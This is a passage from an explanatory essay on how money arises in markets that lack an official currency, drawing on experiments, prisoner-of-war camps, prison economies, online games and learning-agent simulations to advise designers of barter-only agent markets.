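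In these experiments, groups with tokens cooperated less in their first game than groups with neither tokens nor balances, and overtook them only with practice. This suggests that people had to discover how to use the tokens and were not simply acting out of habit, although having used money all their lives may have helped them. Agents that learn from scratch would not have this advantage.

Money may also affect whom people choose to deal with. In *Money and the Scale of Cooperation*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2015) let participants choose between a partnership with low rewards and a group of strangers with higher ones, and found that having money available led them to interact on a larger scale. A designer who tests for money only in small, stable groups might underestimate the demand for it.

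### When agents know that trading will end

A token is worth accepting only if there will be a chance to spend it. Jiang and colleagues use this fact to create a market in which money should fail. Three people trade in sequence. The first has a worthless token and offers it to the second in exchange for a good, which loses the producer 1 point and gains the receiver 3. The second can then offer the token to the third for a good, after which the game ends. The third person will never be able to spend the token, so they should refuse it. The second can foresee this and should refuse it too.

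Now suppose the second and third people can't tell which position they are in. If others accept tokens, someone who receives an offer has an even chance of being second and earning 3 − 1 = 2 points, or of being third and losing 1. The average gain is 0.5, so accepting makes sense. Without a token, nobody has a selfish reason to produce in either version.

Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment with 312 students, who mostly played 15 rounds in changing groups of three. When positions were hidden, students produced in 52% of meetings with tokens and 28% without them. When positions were known, the rate with tokens was 35% overall, falling from 43% in the first five rounds to 32% in the last five. Recommending that students produce only for tokens raised the rate to 62% when positions were hidden, but did not help when they were known. The students apparently followed the advice only when it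 was in their interest.

Still, 11 of the 16 people who were always third and received no recommendation said they had accepted a token at least once, though they could never spend it. Asked to choose one or more reasons, six said they wanted to help, six wanted the token for its own sake, and three said they had made a mistake. In another version, the same small groups stayed together and switched roles, and production rose to 50% even though everyone knew their position. Most of those who produced in the second position said they hoped others would return the favour in later rounds. So agents may accept worthless tokens for a time even in a market where, in theory, money cannot work, especially if they keep meeting the same partners.

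This market is also an exception to the rule that a record can replace money. If everyone could see all past actions, they would know their positions and trade would collapse. Tokens work here because they reveal less than a full log. The same problem can arise in a simulation with a fixed number of steps if agents can see how many remain. The reasoning that makes the third person refuse a token should then make agents refuse to give near the end, and a better log won't change that.

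### Barter first or credit first

Menger and Jevons begin with barter and explain money as a way around its difficulties. Writers in a rival tradition argue that money grew out of debt and political authority. Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025) review both traditions in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* and list the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham and the anthropologist David Graeber among those who criticise the barter story as unhistorical and too favourable to markets.

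Ingham sees money as a system of promises to pay. Its essential functions, in his view, are to measure and settle debts, and its use in exchange is secondary. Related traditions in economics emphasise the state, which can make people want a token by accepting it for taxes. Ferraciolli and Araújo point out that standard units of value also existed where markets were not prominent, as in the temple and palace economies of Sumer. Gift-giving also complicates the barter story. Duffy and Puzzello note that many societies without money had elaborate systems in which people gave without an explicit promise of repayment, but everyone understood that the receiver would eventually reciprocate.

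Ferraciolli and Araújo complain that most simulations of the emergence of money assume Menger's account from the start. The modeller supplies several goods and agents who swap them, then watches one good become more widely accepted. Debts, authorities and the choice of a unit of value are missing, so the simulation cannot show whether money would have come from them instead. This is a fair criticism of such models as history, but it matters less to someone designing a barter-only market, which really will start with goods and swaps. Ferraciolli and Araújo also concede that the criticism only partly applies to mainstream economics, where newer work deals with gifts, reciprocity and social memory, and they challenge the critics to turn their own accounts into formal models.

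The theories give different predictions for agents with perfect logs. If Menger is right, logs make little difference when agents only swap goods on the spot, because they will still prefer goods that are easy to trade away later. If Kocherlakota is right, agents that can give goods or refuse to give them don't need tokens, though a token might still appear. If the credit theorists are right, a log is a likely place for money to start, because agents need a common unit to keep track of what they owe each other.

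The credit account also suggests checking what agents owe the operator. If a platform charges every agent a regular fee payable only in apples, even agents that don't eat apples have a reason to want them. The operator is then supporting apples as money, much as a state supports a currency by accepting it for taxes.

### When a ledger becomes a currency

Suppose Cleo gives Ben a toothbrush and Ben gives Ann some chickens, and the ledger shows that Ben owes Cleo and Ann owes Ben. If Ben can settle his debt by transferring Ann's debt to Cleo, then Ann owes Cleo and can repay her in apples. Ben has paid for his toothbrush with a claim on Ann. If other agents accept claims on Ann because they can pass them on too, those claims are money, even though the ledger records only favours owed.

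It doesn't matter whether a debt is recorded as a book entry or a token. An essay from the LPE Project, on law and political economy, describes how either can serve as the lender's claim. A ban on tokens therefore does little if agents can transfer entries in a ledger. Agents may still not use transferable debts as money, as happened with the language-model agents whose IOUs failed to become money.

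A ledger can act as a currency even without a transfer function. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, giving to one person raised the giver's balance, which anyone else could take into account, so in principle people could earn with one partner and spend with another. The balances were close to a currency with an unlimited overdraft. Publishing only the individual trades might not prevent this, because agents could calculate the balances themselves.

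Credit tied to one partner, like eMule's, cannot circulate, but this also makes it useless in a three-way loop. For example, Ben earns credit with Ann by giving her chickens, but he can't use it to get the toothbrush he needs from Cleo.

A designer could instead publish only whether each agent has refused a reasonable request. Cleo could then give to Ben because he is in good standing, and Ben would have no balance to hoard or transfer. But this system does not limit how much an agent can take. An agent that asks for ten toothbrushes and gives away one chicken stays in good standing as long as nobody asks it for another chicken.

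## Predicting which good becomes money: camps and prisons

Agents who need money but have no official currency have to use something they already trade. Prisoner-of-war camps and prisons show which goods people choose. Every inmate had used money before arriving, so these cases are evidence about which good becomes money, but they provide little evidence about whether agents who had never used money would think of it.

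### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

The most detailed account, *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945), was written by a former prisoner. It describes officers' camps in the Second World War that usually held 1,200 to 2,500 people. The prisoners lived on German rations and Red Cross parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, tinned beef, chocolate, sugar and cigarettes. Everyone received roughly the same amounts, but tastes differed, so most people could gain by trading.

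The prisoners began with gifts and soon moved to swaps, such as a non-smoker trading his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate ration. Prices varied so much from place to place that, according to one story, a padre went round the camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete food parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes.

Within about a month, prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes ("cheese for seven"). Each bungalow then put up a notice board where people listed what they wanted and offered. The boards made cigarette prices widely known, and after that even non-smokers would sell for cigarettes and spend them later. Cigarettes had become commodity money, and a non-profit shop run by the prisoners accepted nothing else. Shirts there averaged 80 cigarettes, while a laundryman charged two per garment and an artist 30 for a good pastel portrait.

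The camps also had an official currency, the German Reichsmark, but prisoners used it only to pay gambling debts because the canteen sold so little.

Middlemen profited from price differences. One who spoke Urdu bought meat from Sikh prisoners and sold them butter and jam. As others joined this trade, prices in the Indian wing came closer to those in the rest of the camp. Another middleman started with about 50 cigarettes, bought food on the day it was issued and sold it just before the next issue, when people were running out. The price of bread, for instance, rose from seven cigarettes to eight the night before a new ration. Most prisoners disliked middlemen, but almost everyone dealt with one at some point.

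Cigarettes of every brand had the same value in trade, so prisoners smoked the good ones and spent the bad ones. This is an example of Gresham's law, the economic principle that people keep good money and spend bad money when both are accepted at the same value. At one point the Red Cross issued pipe tobacco in place of cigarettes. An ounce traded for 25 cigarettes but made 30 hand-rolled ones, so prisoners broke up their machine-made cigarettes and re-rolled the tobacco. Sellers then had to inspect every cigarette, and refused thin ones or demanded extra.

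### When the cigarettes ran out

The Red Cross normally issued 25 or 50 cigarettes per person each week. Prisoners smoked the cigarettes they used as money, so when deliveries stopped, stocks soon ran out, prices fell and people bartered more. When several hundred thousand cigarettes arrived within a fortnight, prices soared, then fell again as people smoked them. Rumours also moved prices. One morning in March 1945, Radford heard that parcels were coming and sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, after earlier failing to get three for it. By ten o'clock someone had denied the rumour, and nobody would pay even two.

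In the summer of 1944, the prisoners tried to protect a new restaurant from these swings by issuing paper money, the Bully Mark. The shop bought food with the notes, and people could spend them at the shop or the restaurant. Food in stock backed every note at a fixed price, such as 45 marks for a tin of milk. A Bully Mark was worth one cigarette at first, and it briefly looked as if it might replace cigarettes.

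In August, supplies of both parcels and cigarettes halved. People no longer wanted to give up good food for paper that bought snacks and tea, and the shop filled up with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant could not use. The Bully Mark fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then further, until only the restaurant would take it. The notes were fully backed and everyone who held them eventually got full value, but in cups of coffee or prunes instead of things they wanted.

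The organisers also tried to fix food prices and crossed out any notice with a price more than 5% off the official scale. That worked while the restaurant was buying heavily. Once some foods became scarcer than others, sellers moved to a black market and the organisers gave up.

The prisoners' commodity money failed when the last Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945. Barter made up a growing share of a shrinking trade. Some prisoners also turned to outside money and began selling food and cigarettes for British pounds, which Radford says was unheard of before.

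### From cigarettes to mackerel

American federal prisons have stricter rules than any barter-only market. Inmates may not hold cash. Their wages and money from relatives go into an account that they can spend only at the prison shop, or commissary. In *Mackerel* (2007), a federal prisoner explains that inmates also may not give or sell anything to each other, or borrow from each other, and says this is "surely" the most widely violated rule in prison. *Prison Econ 101* (Pollock, 2011) quotes the journalist Ben Paynter's observation that inmates cannot trade the money in their accounts but can trade what they buy with it.

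For decades prisoners mostly traded cigarettes. A federal prisoner who entered prison in the 1990s told The Daily Beast that a piece of chicken cost one pack, and some marijuana or home-made alcohol cost two or three cartons. A man who spent half a century in Pennsylvania's prisons told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that he always kept tobacco in his cell in case he needed to buy something or help a friend stay out of debt.

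The federal prison smoking ban came in stages, although prisoners and reporters generally date it to 2004. According to *The Case for Smoking in Prison* (The Marshall Project, 2015), the Federal Bureau of Prisons removed tobacco from its commissaries in 2006 and formally prohibited possession only in January 2015. Inmates began switching to mackerel as currency before either restriction, according to a former inmate who left prison in 2003 and was interviewed for *Mackerel Economics in Prison Leads to Appreciation for Oily Fillets* (Scheck, 2008).

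Mackerel was an odd choice, since hardly anyone except weightlifters wanted to eat it. Inmates used it mainly because a can or pouch cost about a dollar and so could stand in for one. Scheck reports that a haircut cost two "macks". In 2007, one importer sold more than $1 million of mackerel to federal commissaries. That was about half of its sales to them, and more than it sold them of tuna, crab, chicken or oysters. The importer had also tried to interest discount stores in mackerel, with little success.

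Different federal prisons used different goods as money. At Lompoc in California, a lawyer serving nine months found that half a book of stamps bought a piece of fruit, although other inmates there paid in mackerel. Elsewhere in the West, inmates used cans of tuna or PowerBars.

Officials limited how much inmates could stockpile. They could also send anyone they caught bartering to an isolation unit, take away commissary privileges or cut the good-behaviour credit that shortens a sentence. Wardens disliked cans because inmates could make knives from them, so suppliers switched to soft pouches, and the pouches became money instead. One inmate at a Florida camp ran a shop from his locker and rented half of someone else's when he ran out of room. Inmates still used mackerel as money when The Takeout's *Why Prisoners Pay Each Other In Fish* (2023) described the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried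 paying with it.

Mackerel has almost no value outside prison, so inmates nearing release spend their stock or give it away. It still works as money because other inmates expect to stay longer and new ones keep arriving.

### Why ramen replaced cigarettes where smoking was legal

A prison's money can change without a smoking ban. *Ramen Politics* (Gibson-Light, 2017) draws on 18 months of fieldwork in an American men's state prison and 82 interviews with prisoners and staff. Packets of instant ramen noodles, which inmates call soups, had overtaken cigarettes as money there. The prison had no smoking ban (Marketplace, 2016).

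Gibson-Light attributes the change to worse food. According to The Irish Times' *Ramen noodles ‘overtaking tobacco’ as US prison currency*, after a new catering company took over in the early 2000s, meals went from three hot ones a day to two hot and one cold on weekdays and only two meals a day at weekends. Inmates who worked and exercised were short of calories. Ramen was cheap, kept well and filled them up. It displaced stamps and envelopes as well as cigarettes, and inmates used it to pay for laundry and to gamble.

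A packet of ramen cost 59 cents at the commissary but traded for much more. Two packets bought a sweatshirt worth $10.81, or about $5.40 per packet, while one packet bought five cigarettes worth $2. Paynter attributes such gaps between trade value and shop price to prisons' tight control over how much of each good is in circulation. Hunger probably contributed too, since a packet that someone needs for dinner is worth more to them than its price. Some inmates bought ramen on credit from illegal stores, and failing to repay could lead to fights.

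This is good evidence for one prison. Gibson-Light also points to studies of other prisons where food was increasingly used as money. The Tulsa Flyer's *What it means to eat behind bars in Oklahoma prisons* (2026) still describes food as currency.

### Which properties predict the winner

Six properties come up repeatedly in these cases. A good is more likely to become money if it keeps well, has uniform units, suits small purchases, is easy to recognise, has a steady supply, and appeals to enough people. Jevons published a similar list in 1875, so the list wasn't devised to fit these examples. The table compares some goods that became money with some that never did or later stopped being money.

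| Good | Keeps | Units alike and easy to check | Suits small purchases | Supply | Wanted for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made cigarettes in the camp | yes | mostly | yes | good until deliveries stopped | by many |
| Hand-rolled cigarettes in the camp | yes | no | yes | good for a time | by many |
| Bread rations in the camp | for days | yes | poorly | twice a week | by everyone |
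| Bully Marks | yes | yes | yes | limited by food stocks | no |
| Mackerel pouches | yes | yes | yes, about $1 | commissary | by few |
| Ramen packets | yes | yes | yes, 59 cents | commissary | by many |
| Smuggled cigarettes after a ban | yes | mostly | poorly | risky | by many |

A good that does not keep is ruled out as money, but durability alone does not determine which good becomes money. Bread held its value better than any other food in the last months of Radford's camp, but it could not replace cigarettes as a lasting store of wealth. Tinned carrots would have kept, but they were worth practically nothing.

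The hand-rolled cigarettes are the best test of uniformity because they were otherwise almost the same as the machine-made ones. When cigarettes began to differ from one another, prisoners could no longer safely quote prices in them. Uniformity will rarely distinguish one good from another among software agents, because all apples in a program are usually identical and the program identifies them correctly. Designers can therefore concentrate on the other properties.

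The value of a single unit has to suit the things people buy. The Daily Beast reports that after the federal ban, a smuggled pack of cigarettes could cost $200, or about $10 a cigarette, which is too much for a two-dollar haircut. Cigarettes still kept well and smokers still wanted them, but they had become too expensive to be a convenient way to pay.

Steady supply mattered in both the camp and the prisons. Cigarettes worked well as money in the camp while the Red Cross delivered them, but trade partly reverted to barter each time deliveries stopped. In prisons, commissary goods have an advantage because inmates can restock them every week. In a simulation, the equivalent would be a durable good that agents can keep producing.

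Demand is harder to use as a predictor. Ramen caught on as money because more people wanted to eat it, but mackerel caught on although few did. Heavy demand can also be a drawback, as when prisoners in the camp smoked the cigarettes they used as money. Some direct use may help a good get started, since anyone stuck with it can consume it or sell it to someone who will. Mackerel's price of about a dollar probably did much to get it started. Inmates already thought in dollars, and agents with no prior unit of account would have no such price to copy.

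A designer can use these properties to shortlist goods, but not to predict which one will become money. Stamps, tuna, PowerBars and mackerel all did reasonably well on them, and inmates in different prisons settled on different ones. Most of these goods also have a low storage cost, which the theory puts first, because they are small and need no refrigeration.

### What happened when officials banned the money

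A tobacco ban in the federal prisons led prisoners to use stamps and fish as money instead. Something similar happened in England, where the prison service banned smoking in closed prisons between 2015 and 2018 and sold e-cigarettes as a substitute. Jayes, Waddingham and colleagues (2023), in *A Qualitative Study of the Implementation and Continued Delivery*, interviewed 28 people involved in running the policy. They described e-cigarette refill capsules becoming a new currency, with the same kinds of debt and bullying that tobacco had brought. A couple of staff thought prisoners bought the strongest capsules because weaker ones traded for less.

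The prisons responded by capping how many capsules a prisoner could buy each week, and an employee at one closed prison described a limit of ten. Nobody in the study reports whether this stopped the capsules from circulating. A cap of ten makes it harder to build up wealth, but it leaves plenty of capsules for everyday payments.

Jayes and colleagues conclude that removing tobacco leads prisoners to put a monetary value on something else, citing the switch to ramen. Gibson-Light's prison does not support that conclusion, because tobacco was still legal there, but the federal and English cases and the example of stamps do. An imprisoned writer in Filter's *How Prison Smoking Bans Created a Health Crisis* says many prisons have banned stamps because inmates used them as currency, and names ramen as an obvious alternative.

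A ban also changes the market for the banned good. *Smoke 'Em if You Got 'Em* (2001), based on case studies of 16 American jails and prisons, describes how bans can turn a fairly harmless trade in cigarettes into a more troublesome black market. Filter's *Tobacco Bans in Our Prisons Are Rich Pickings for Me* gives prices from the mid-1990s. Officers bought a carton of ten packs for $16 and sold each pack for $10. Inmates then resold the cigarettes for $1 each, so a $16 carton ended up selling for $200. Buyers mostly paid in stamps, ramen, toiletries and coffee.

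One ban in Radford's camp did hold, the ban on trading Red Cross toilet articles, which were scarce and went only to people who really needed them. Radford says law and opinion together enforced it. This ban had two advantages over a ban on money: almost everyone agreed with it, and people could still trade everything else.

### Payments outside the walls

Inmates cannot use mackerel to pay people who live outside the prison, so those who want to bribe an officer today need money that the officer can spend at home. Cigarettes worked as bribes in one German camp, where a few would persuade a sentry to let a prisoner visit another compound. WSB-TV's *Former correctional officer took $80K to smuggle meth, phones into Georgia prison* (September 2026) reported the sentencing of an officer who had admitted taking more than $80,000 in bribes at a federal prison. That sum in mackerel would be tens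 of thousands of pouches, which would be of little use to her. Prosecutors said inmates paid her through Cash App, a mobile payment service.

Inmates can also settle debts with each other this way. Ask the Inmate's *Why Would an Inmate Ask You to Send Money Through Cash App* (2025), a page on an advice site, says the most common reason for such a request is that the inmate owes another inmate, and that the relative sends the money to someone outside who is connected to the creditor. It gives no figures for how often this happens. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Options for Family and Friends to Send Inmates Money* (March 2026) warned families that Cash App, Venmo, PayPal and Chime were not authorised ways to send money to inmates.

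Limits on what fits in a locker do nothing about these payments, because the money never enters the prison.

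## Online games without a working official currency

The makers of an online game have more control than prison officials, who can remove a good from the commissary but can't change what it does. Game makers decide what every object is for, how often it appears and whether players can trade it, so games are the closest human test of a designer's trading rules. But players, like prisoners, already know about money, and they can also talk to each other outside the game.

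In two of the games below, Asheron's Call and Diablo II, players largely stopped using the official currency to trade with each other. The other two, Path of Exile and Team Fortress 2, began without an official currency.

### Asheron's Call

In this fantasy game, computer-controlled merchants bought and sold goods for official money. *Rubicite Breastplate Priced to Move, Cheap* (Burke, 2002) reports that players mostly bartered with each other, or paid in goods such as crystal shards and "sturdy iron keys". *Measuring Inflation within Virtual Economies using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stephens and Exton) reports that official money had become so inflated that shards replaced it. The money supply grew as people played, because merchants paid fixed prices for the loot players got by killing monsters. The makers tried to remove some of this money by charging for spell ingredients that players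 had to keep replacing.

Shards were valuable because players could forge them into the best armour in the game. Then one of the monthly updates made newly forged armour much less desirable. Shards lost much of their value, while anyone who already owned the older armour became far wealthier. Burke says players had no warning and often struggled to find out whether the designers had intended such effects. A designer who changes a good's usefulness may therefore wipe out players' savings by accident.

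Experienced traders published suggested prices on unofficial websites, but only a small group followed them. Players gave powerful items to friends, and guilds hoarded them. Goods never wore out, so many players kept spare characters, called mules, just to store them. Some cheaters found a bug that let them duplicate certain items by crashing part of the game's servers. Nobody could see how many shards or keys were in circulation, so players couldn't tell how much copying had diluted their value.

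### Diablo II

Diablo II had gold as its currency, but players could not use it for expensive purchases. According to the Manila Bulletin, a character could hold only about 3.4 million gold, while many rare items were worth 10 million or more, and characters lost some of their gold when they died. *The Origins of Money in Diablo II* (McCaffrey, 2021) describes how players resorted to barter and then gradually developed a commodity money.

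That money was at first a ring called the Stone of Jordan. It improved all of a character's skills, so every type of character could use it, whereas a sorceress had little use for a sword. It was also small, and characters had little room to carry things. Rhizome's *Skins, Chips, and Stone of Jordans* recounts that players began to value other items in rings.

Salter and Stein (2016), in *Endogenous currency formation in an online environment*, used records from a traders' message board to document how a currency emerged and how stable it was. They emphasize the difficulty of exchange itself more than traders' lack of information. If the same holds for agents, making direct trade easier will do more to prevent a currency than giving them better information about goods.

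According to a commentary on this research from the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics, players first posted lists of what they had and wanted. They then noticed that some items, such as runes and gems, were easier to sell, and began to acquire them to trade on. Eventually they published price lists and exchange rates, much as the notice boards in Radford's camp had spread cigarette prices.

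Players also made illegitimate copies of the ring. Rhizome says it remained the standard until 2001, when an update changed its powers. It may have lasted longer, because a columnist on the fan site PureDiablo still called it the primary currency when a later update added a monster that consumed Stones of Jordan. PureDiablo now says that traders use runes, which it describes as portable and limited in supply. However, GameBanshee's *Diablo Player Economies Analyzed* reports that rampant copying once greatly increased the number of high runes. Counterfeiting may have helped end the ring's use as money, but players replaced it with another good rather than returning to gold.

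A companion paper, *Currency Emergence in Absence of State Influence*, uses message-board records to argue against the theory that money needs a state behind it, since nobody in the game could impose taxes or debts. The Mises Institute commentary objects that Blizzard resembled a state because it could rewrite the rules whenever it liked. This matters to a designer because Blizzard decided how useful and how common the ring would be, even though it never told players to use it.

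### Path of Exile

Grinding Gear Games, the maker of Path of Exile, had studied these improvised currencies and set out to build a game around them. Its *Dev Diary* gives several reasons for leaving out gold. A game with gold needs compulsory expenses, such as repairs, to control inflation. People collect gold in bulk to sell to other players. A steady income also makes playing feel like a treadmill.

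Monsters instead dropped orbs and other crafting items, each of which was used up when a player changed a piece of equipment with it. A Chaos Sphere, for example, gave a rare item new random properties. The designers wanted these items to be uniform, useful, scarce and easy to carry, because they had found that successful player-made currencies had those properties. They also warned that players might pick another currency if a game's official one lacked these properties.

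In most trades of crafting items during early tests, the recipient used the item immediately, which is ordinary barter. One developer gave a tester two Chaos Spheres for a better sword. The tester had an even better one and wanted the spheres to improve his bow, so the two had a double coincidence of wants. Other testers saved their orbs to spend when something good came up for sale.

*How Does Menger Hold Up Today?* (2014) finds that a commonly accepted medium of exchange did emerge in the released game, and that Menger's account fits the case better than Kiyotaki and Wright's. Mein-MMO's *Path of Exile finally introduces gold* counts about 30 items that players traded in this way. Players did not use them all equally. In *GOLD*, a 2025 thread on the game's forum, a player tells a newcomer that most trades use the rarer orbs (chaos, exalted and divine). The makers designed orbs to work as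 currency, so this is weak evidence that players will invent money unprompted, but better evidence that they will narrow a long list of candidates to a few.

Grinding Gear Games wanted trade to be possible but slow, so it refused to build an auction house. Its *Trade Manifesto* argues that easy trade would let players finish equipping their characters in fewer steps, force the company to make good finds rarer, widen the gap between heavy traders and everyone else, and help bots.

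Players built most of an auction house anyway. The official forum let players display items and checked that they still owned them, so players used their posts as shops. Others wrote programs that copied the shops into searchable databases. Sellers then downloaded tools to manage their shops and gave those tools their account details or login session codes. Worried about the security risk, the company began to publish sellers' listings directly to trading sites. In November 2017 it launched its own search site, as Esports Edition's *GGG Launches Official Path of Exile Trading Site* (2017) reported. Buyers still had to message a seller and meet them in the game, a last obstacle to instant trade that the company kept deliberately.

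This partly changed in July 2024, when Grinding Gear Games announced an official exchange for orbs and most other stackable goods. Players enter what they have, what they want and their preferred ratio, and the exchange makes the swap once another player's offer matches. The company said this would spare players "the nuisance of price fixers and people who never respond". Price fixers post false low prices, hoping unwary sellers will copy them.

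PoE Vault's *Settlers of Kalguur League Mechanic Guide* explains that gold arrived in the same update, but players cannot trade it with each other. They earn it by playing and spend it on hiring workers, resetting skills and paying a fee for each order on the exchange. According to PoE Vault, the fee is meant to stop people from reselling goods all day from safety, since they have to go out and play to earn more gold. GamingBolt's *Path of Exile's Currency Exchange Market is Not Available in Standard Leagues* adds that players lose the fee if they cancel an order, and can have only ten orders open at once. Gold therefore limits how much a middleman can trade.

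The company called the exchange an experiment and at first left it out of the game's permanent leagues. About a year later it made both gold and the exchange part of the core game, according to patch notes on PoEDB. Orbs still served as money.

### Team Fortress 2

The best records come from Team Fortress 2, a team shooting game whose owner, Valve, gave researchers a complete log of trades. In *On Cooperation, Coordination, and Virtual Economies* (2016), Baumer and his co-authors analyse more than 70 million trades made between August 2011 and May 2013. Valve's trading screen supported only barter and supplied no currency. The valuable items were mostly hats and other decorations that gave players little or no advantage.

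Players settled on several currencies for different price ranges. They generally used scrap metal for cheap items, keys for mid-priced ones, Bill's Hats for expensive ones and Earbuds for the most expensive. They could not split a key or a hat, so no single good suited every purchase. By the end, keys, which opened crates of random prizes, made up more than 20% of the value traded. Valve sold keys for $2.49, which tied them to outside money. It had once given away Bill's Hats and Earbuds in promotions but no longer supplied them.

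Baumer says these currencies emerged within weeks, but the timing is uncertain. The thesis dates the trading platform to September 2010 in some places and September 2011 in another. If the earlier date is right, players had been trading for almost a year before the log began and may already have settled on their currencies.

The log also records a group of 88 automated accounts, apparently under one owner, that initiated 17.5% of all trades in the game's items and made a gross margin of about 2.1%. Other players usually gave the group an item first and collected something else later, so in effect the group took deposits and gave credit. This was possible because Valve's platform allowed one-way transfers, which made up 41% of trades. Fruit Market's swap-only rule would have prevented these deposits and credit.

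### How representative these games are

Researchers write about games in which a currency emerges, because there is much less to report when players keep bartering or hardly trade. These four games therefore show that a substitute currency can arise under several sets of rules, but not how often one does.

They may also exaggerate how many people use it. Message boards record the habits of keen traders, and Grinding Gear Games says that most Path of Exile players never trade. Baumer's log avoids this second problem because it also includes occasional traders, and the median trader in it made only four exchanges.

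### Which restrictions worked

Binding an item to its owner did the most to keep that item from becoming money. Asheron's Call had "no-drop" items that players could not give to anyone else, and Path of Exile's gold works in the same way. But binding some items does not keep others from becoming money, and Grinding Gear Games refuses to bind equipment because players would then lose the resale value of anything they used. According to a player's comment on Grinding Gear Games' *Dev Diary*, Diablo III had a milder version that let people trade an item only for a limited time and only with players who were present when it dropped. That lets friends share what they find but makes it hard for an item to circulate among strangers.

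Making goods disappear when used did not stop them from becoming money. Path of Exile's orbs and Team Fortress 2's keys disappear when someone uses them, but they can change hands any number of times before then. Using them up may even make them better money, because it keeps the supply from growing without limit. In Ultima Online, another early game that Burke describes, items wore out, but so slowly that many players still hoarded vast amounts.

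Official matching gave players a reason to stop using outside sites, at least for the goods it covered. Destructoid's *Path of Exiles 3.25 Settlers of Kalguur detailed* notes that players still had to trade equipment by hand after Path of Exile's exchange opened. Matching did not remove the demand for money, though. At the end of 2012, Valve made trading easier by moving from barter to a marketplace where players sold items at posted prices for store credit, counted in their local currency.

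### Sales for real money

None of these restrictions prevented players from selling things outside the game. Burke dates the first online auction of Ultima Online's currency to March 1999. By early 2001, players of Ultima Online, Asheron's Call and EverQuest sold $5,000 to $12,000 of virtual goods on eBay on an average day. One EverQuest player made more than $13,000 in six weeks from a single type of item. People also sold whole accounts, some for thousands of dollars. Binding items to accounts does not prevent these sales, because the buyer gets everything in the account.

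Bans mostly made the trade harder to see. When eBay banned sales of virtual goods in 2007, it pushed the trade in Diablo II items "completely under the table", according to The Billfold's *The Diablo Economy* (2013). Blizzard responded by adding an auction house to Diablo III where players could sell items for real money, but closed it in 2014.

In Team Fortress 2, buyers and sellers who did not trust each other used brokers. The seller gave the broker a valuable hat, the buyer paid the seller in dollars, and the broker then gave the hat to the buyer. Each sale appeared in Valve's log as two gifts. Baumer could not see the payments, so he looked for accounts that repeatedly received very valuable items for nothing and soon gave them away for nothing. Brokers like these handled 9 to 15% of trades in the expensive items he sampled.

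## Judging whether people and simple learning programs find the indirect route

The players in these games, like the prisoners, already knew what money was. Kiyotaki and Wright's market is useful for studying what happens without that knowledge, because researchers can work out from theory which trades are worthwhile there, and they have tested both learning programs and people in it.

Indirect trade in this market depends on two discoveries, one much easier than the other. An Ann who swaps apples for a toothbrush immediately lowers her storage costs, so she can learn to do it without realising that she will later trade the toothbrush for a chicken. A Ben who takes apples immediately raises his storage costs, so he has to connect that loss with a gain that may be several rounds away.

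Most learners soon make Ann's discovery, but many never make Ben's. Toothbrushes are therefore likely to become money even among quite simple agents, while apples may not, even where they should in theory.

### Programs that score their own rules

In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) simulated 150 agents, 50 of each type, that knew almost nothing about the market. They learned storage costs and which good they liked only through experience. They also had to learn what to consume, because an agent could eat a good it didn't want, which brought no utility but let it make a new unit of its own product.

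Each type of agent had a list of 72 trading rules and 12 consumption rules. A trading rule might be "if I have a chicken and my partner has a toothbrush, offer to trade". Every rule had a strength, and when several rules applied, the agent followed the strongest one. All 50 agents of a type shared one list, so each learned from the experience of the other 49.

Only consuming the right good brings utility, so the program has to give some of the credit to the trades that led up to it. It does this by passing strength backwards from each decision to the one before. A trading rule receives part of the strength of the consumption rule that acts straight after it. A consumption rule receives the payoff from its own decision, plus part of the strength of the trading rule that acts in the next period. In symbols,

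$$S_e \leftarrow S_e + \frac{1}{n_e}\left[\,b_2 S_c - (1+b_1)S_e\,\right],$$

$$S_c \leftarrow S_c + \frac{1}{n_c}\left[\,U + b_1 S_{e'} - (1+b_2)S_c\,\right],$$

where $S_e$ is the strength of a trading rule, $S_c$ is the strength of the consumption rule that follows it, and $S_{e'}$ is the strength of the next period's trading rule. $U$ is the immediate payoff, $n$ counts how often a rule has acted, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the fractions passed back, which are larger for more specific rules. Dividing by $n$ makes each strength a running average, so it can settle down.

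In the first test, consumption was worth 100, and storage cost 0.1 for toothbrushes, 1 for chickens and 20 for apples. Bens should refuse apples at these costs. After 1,000 periods they did, and Anns were carrying toothbrushes 51% of the time, compared with 50% in theory. The agents had reached the fundamental equilibrium, in which they used toothbrushes as money.

Marimon and colleagues then raised the value of consumption to 500. At that value, Bens should accept apples and hold them about 29% of the time, but after 1,000 periods they were still holding only chickens. They were willing to take apples in trade, but then ate them. Eating an apple gave them no pleasure, but it let them make a new chicken, which was much easier to store. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* reran this experiment and found the same holdings, although its Bens refused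 apples and would have eaten any they got.

Marimon and colleagues attribute this to consumption rules that were too general to distinguish apples from other goods, and to too little experimentation. The credit rule looks like another cause. In QuantEcon's rerun, the rule "eat a toothbrush" reached a strength of about 334. For the most specific rules, $b_2$ is 0.5 and $b_1$ is 0.05, so "trade apples for a toothbrush" would settle at about $0.5 \times 334/1.05 \approx 159$, and would pass back only $0.05 \times 159 \approx 8$ to the rule that kept the apples. The storage cost of apples is 20 per period, so that rule would lose strength even if Ben met a Cleo at the next meeting. Eating the apples and storing a new chicken looks better because its storage cost is only 1. More experimentation would probably not have been enough, because so little of the 500 reached the decision to keep the apples.

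The same kind of program did learn to use a worthless token. Marimon and colleagues gave 48 of the 150 agents a token that nobody could consume and that had no storage cost, and raised the storage costs of the three goods to 9, 14 and 29. All three types of agent came to accept and hold tokens. They repeated Ann's discovery, since the token had the lowest storage cost. When the storage cost of toothbrushes was only 0.1, the agents did not settle on using tokens, probably because toothbrushes were almost as good. A designer who removes the official coin should therefore also look for useless objects that agents can store at no cost, especially if ordinary goods have high storage costs.

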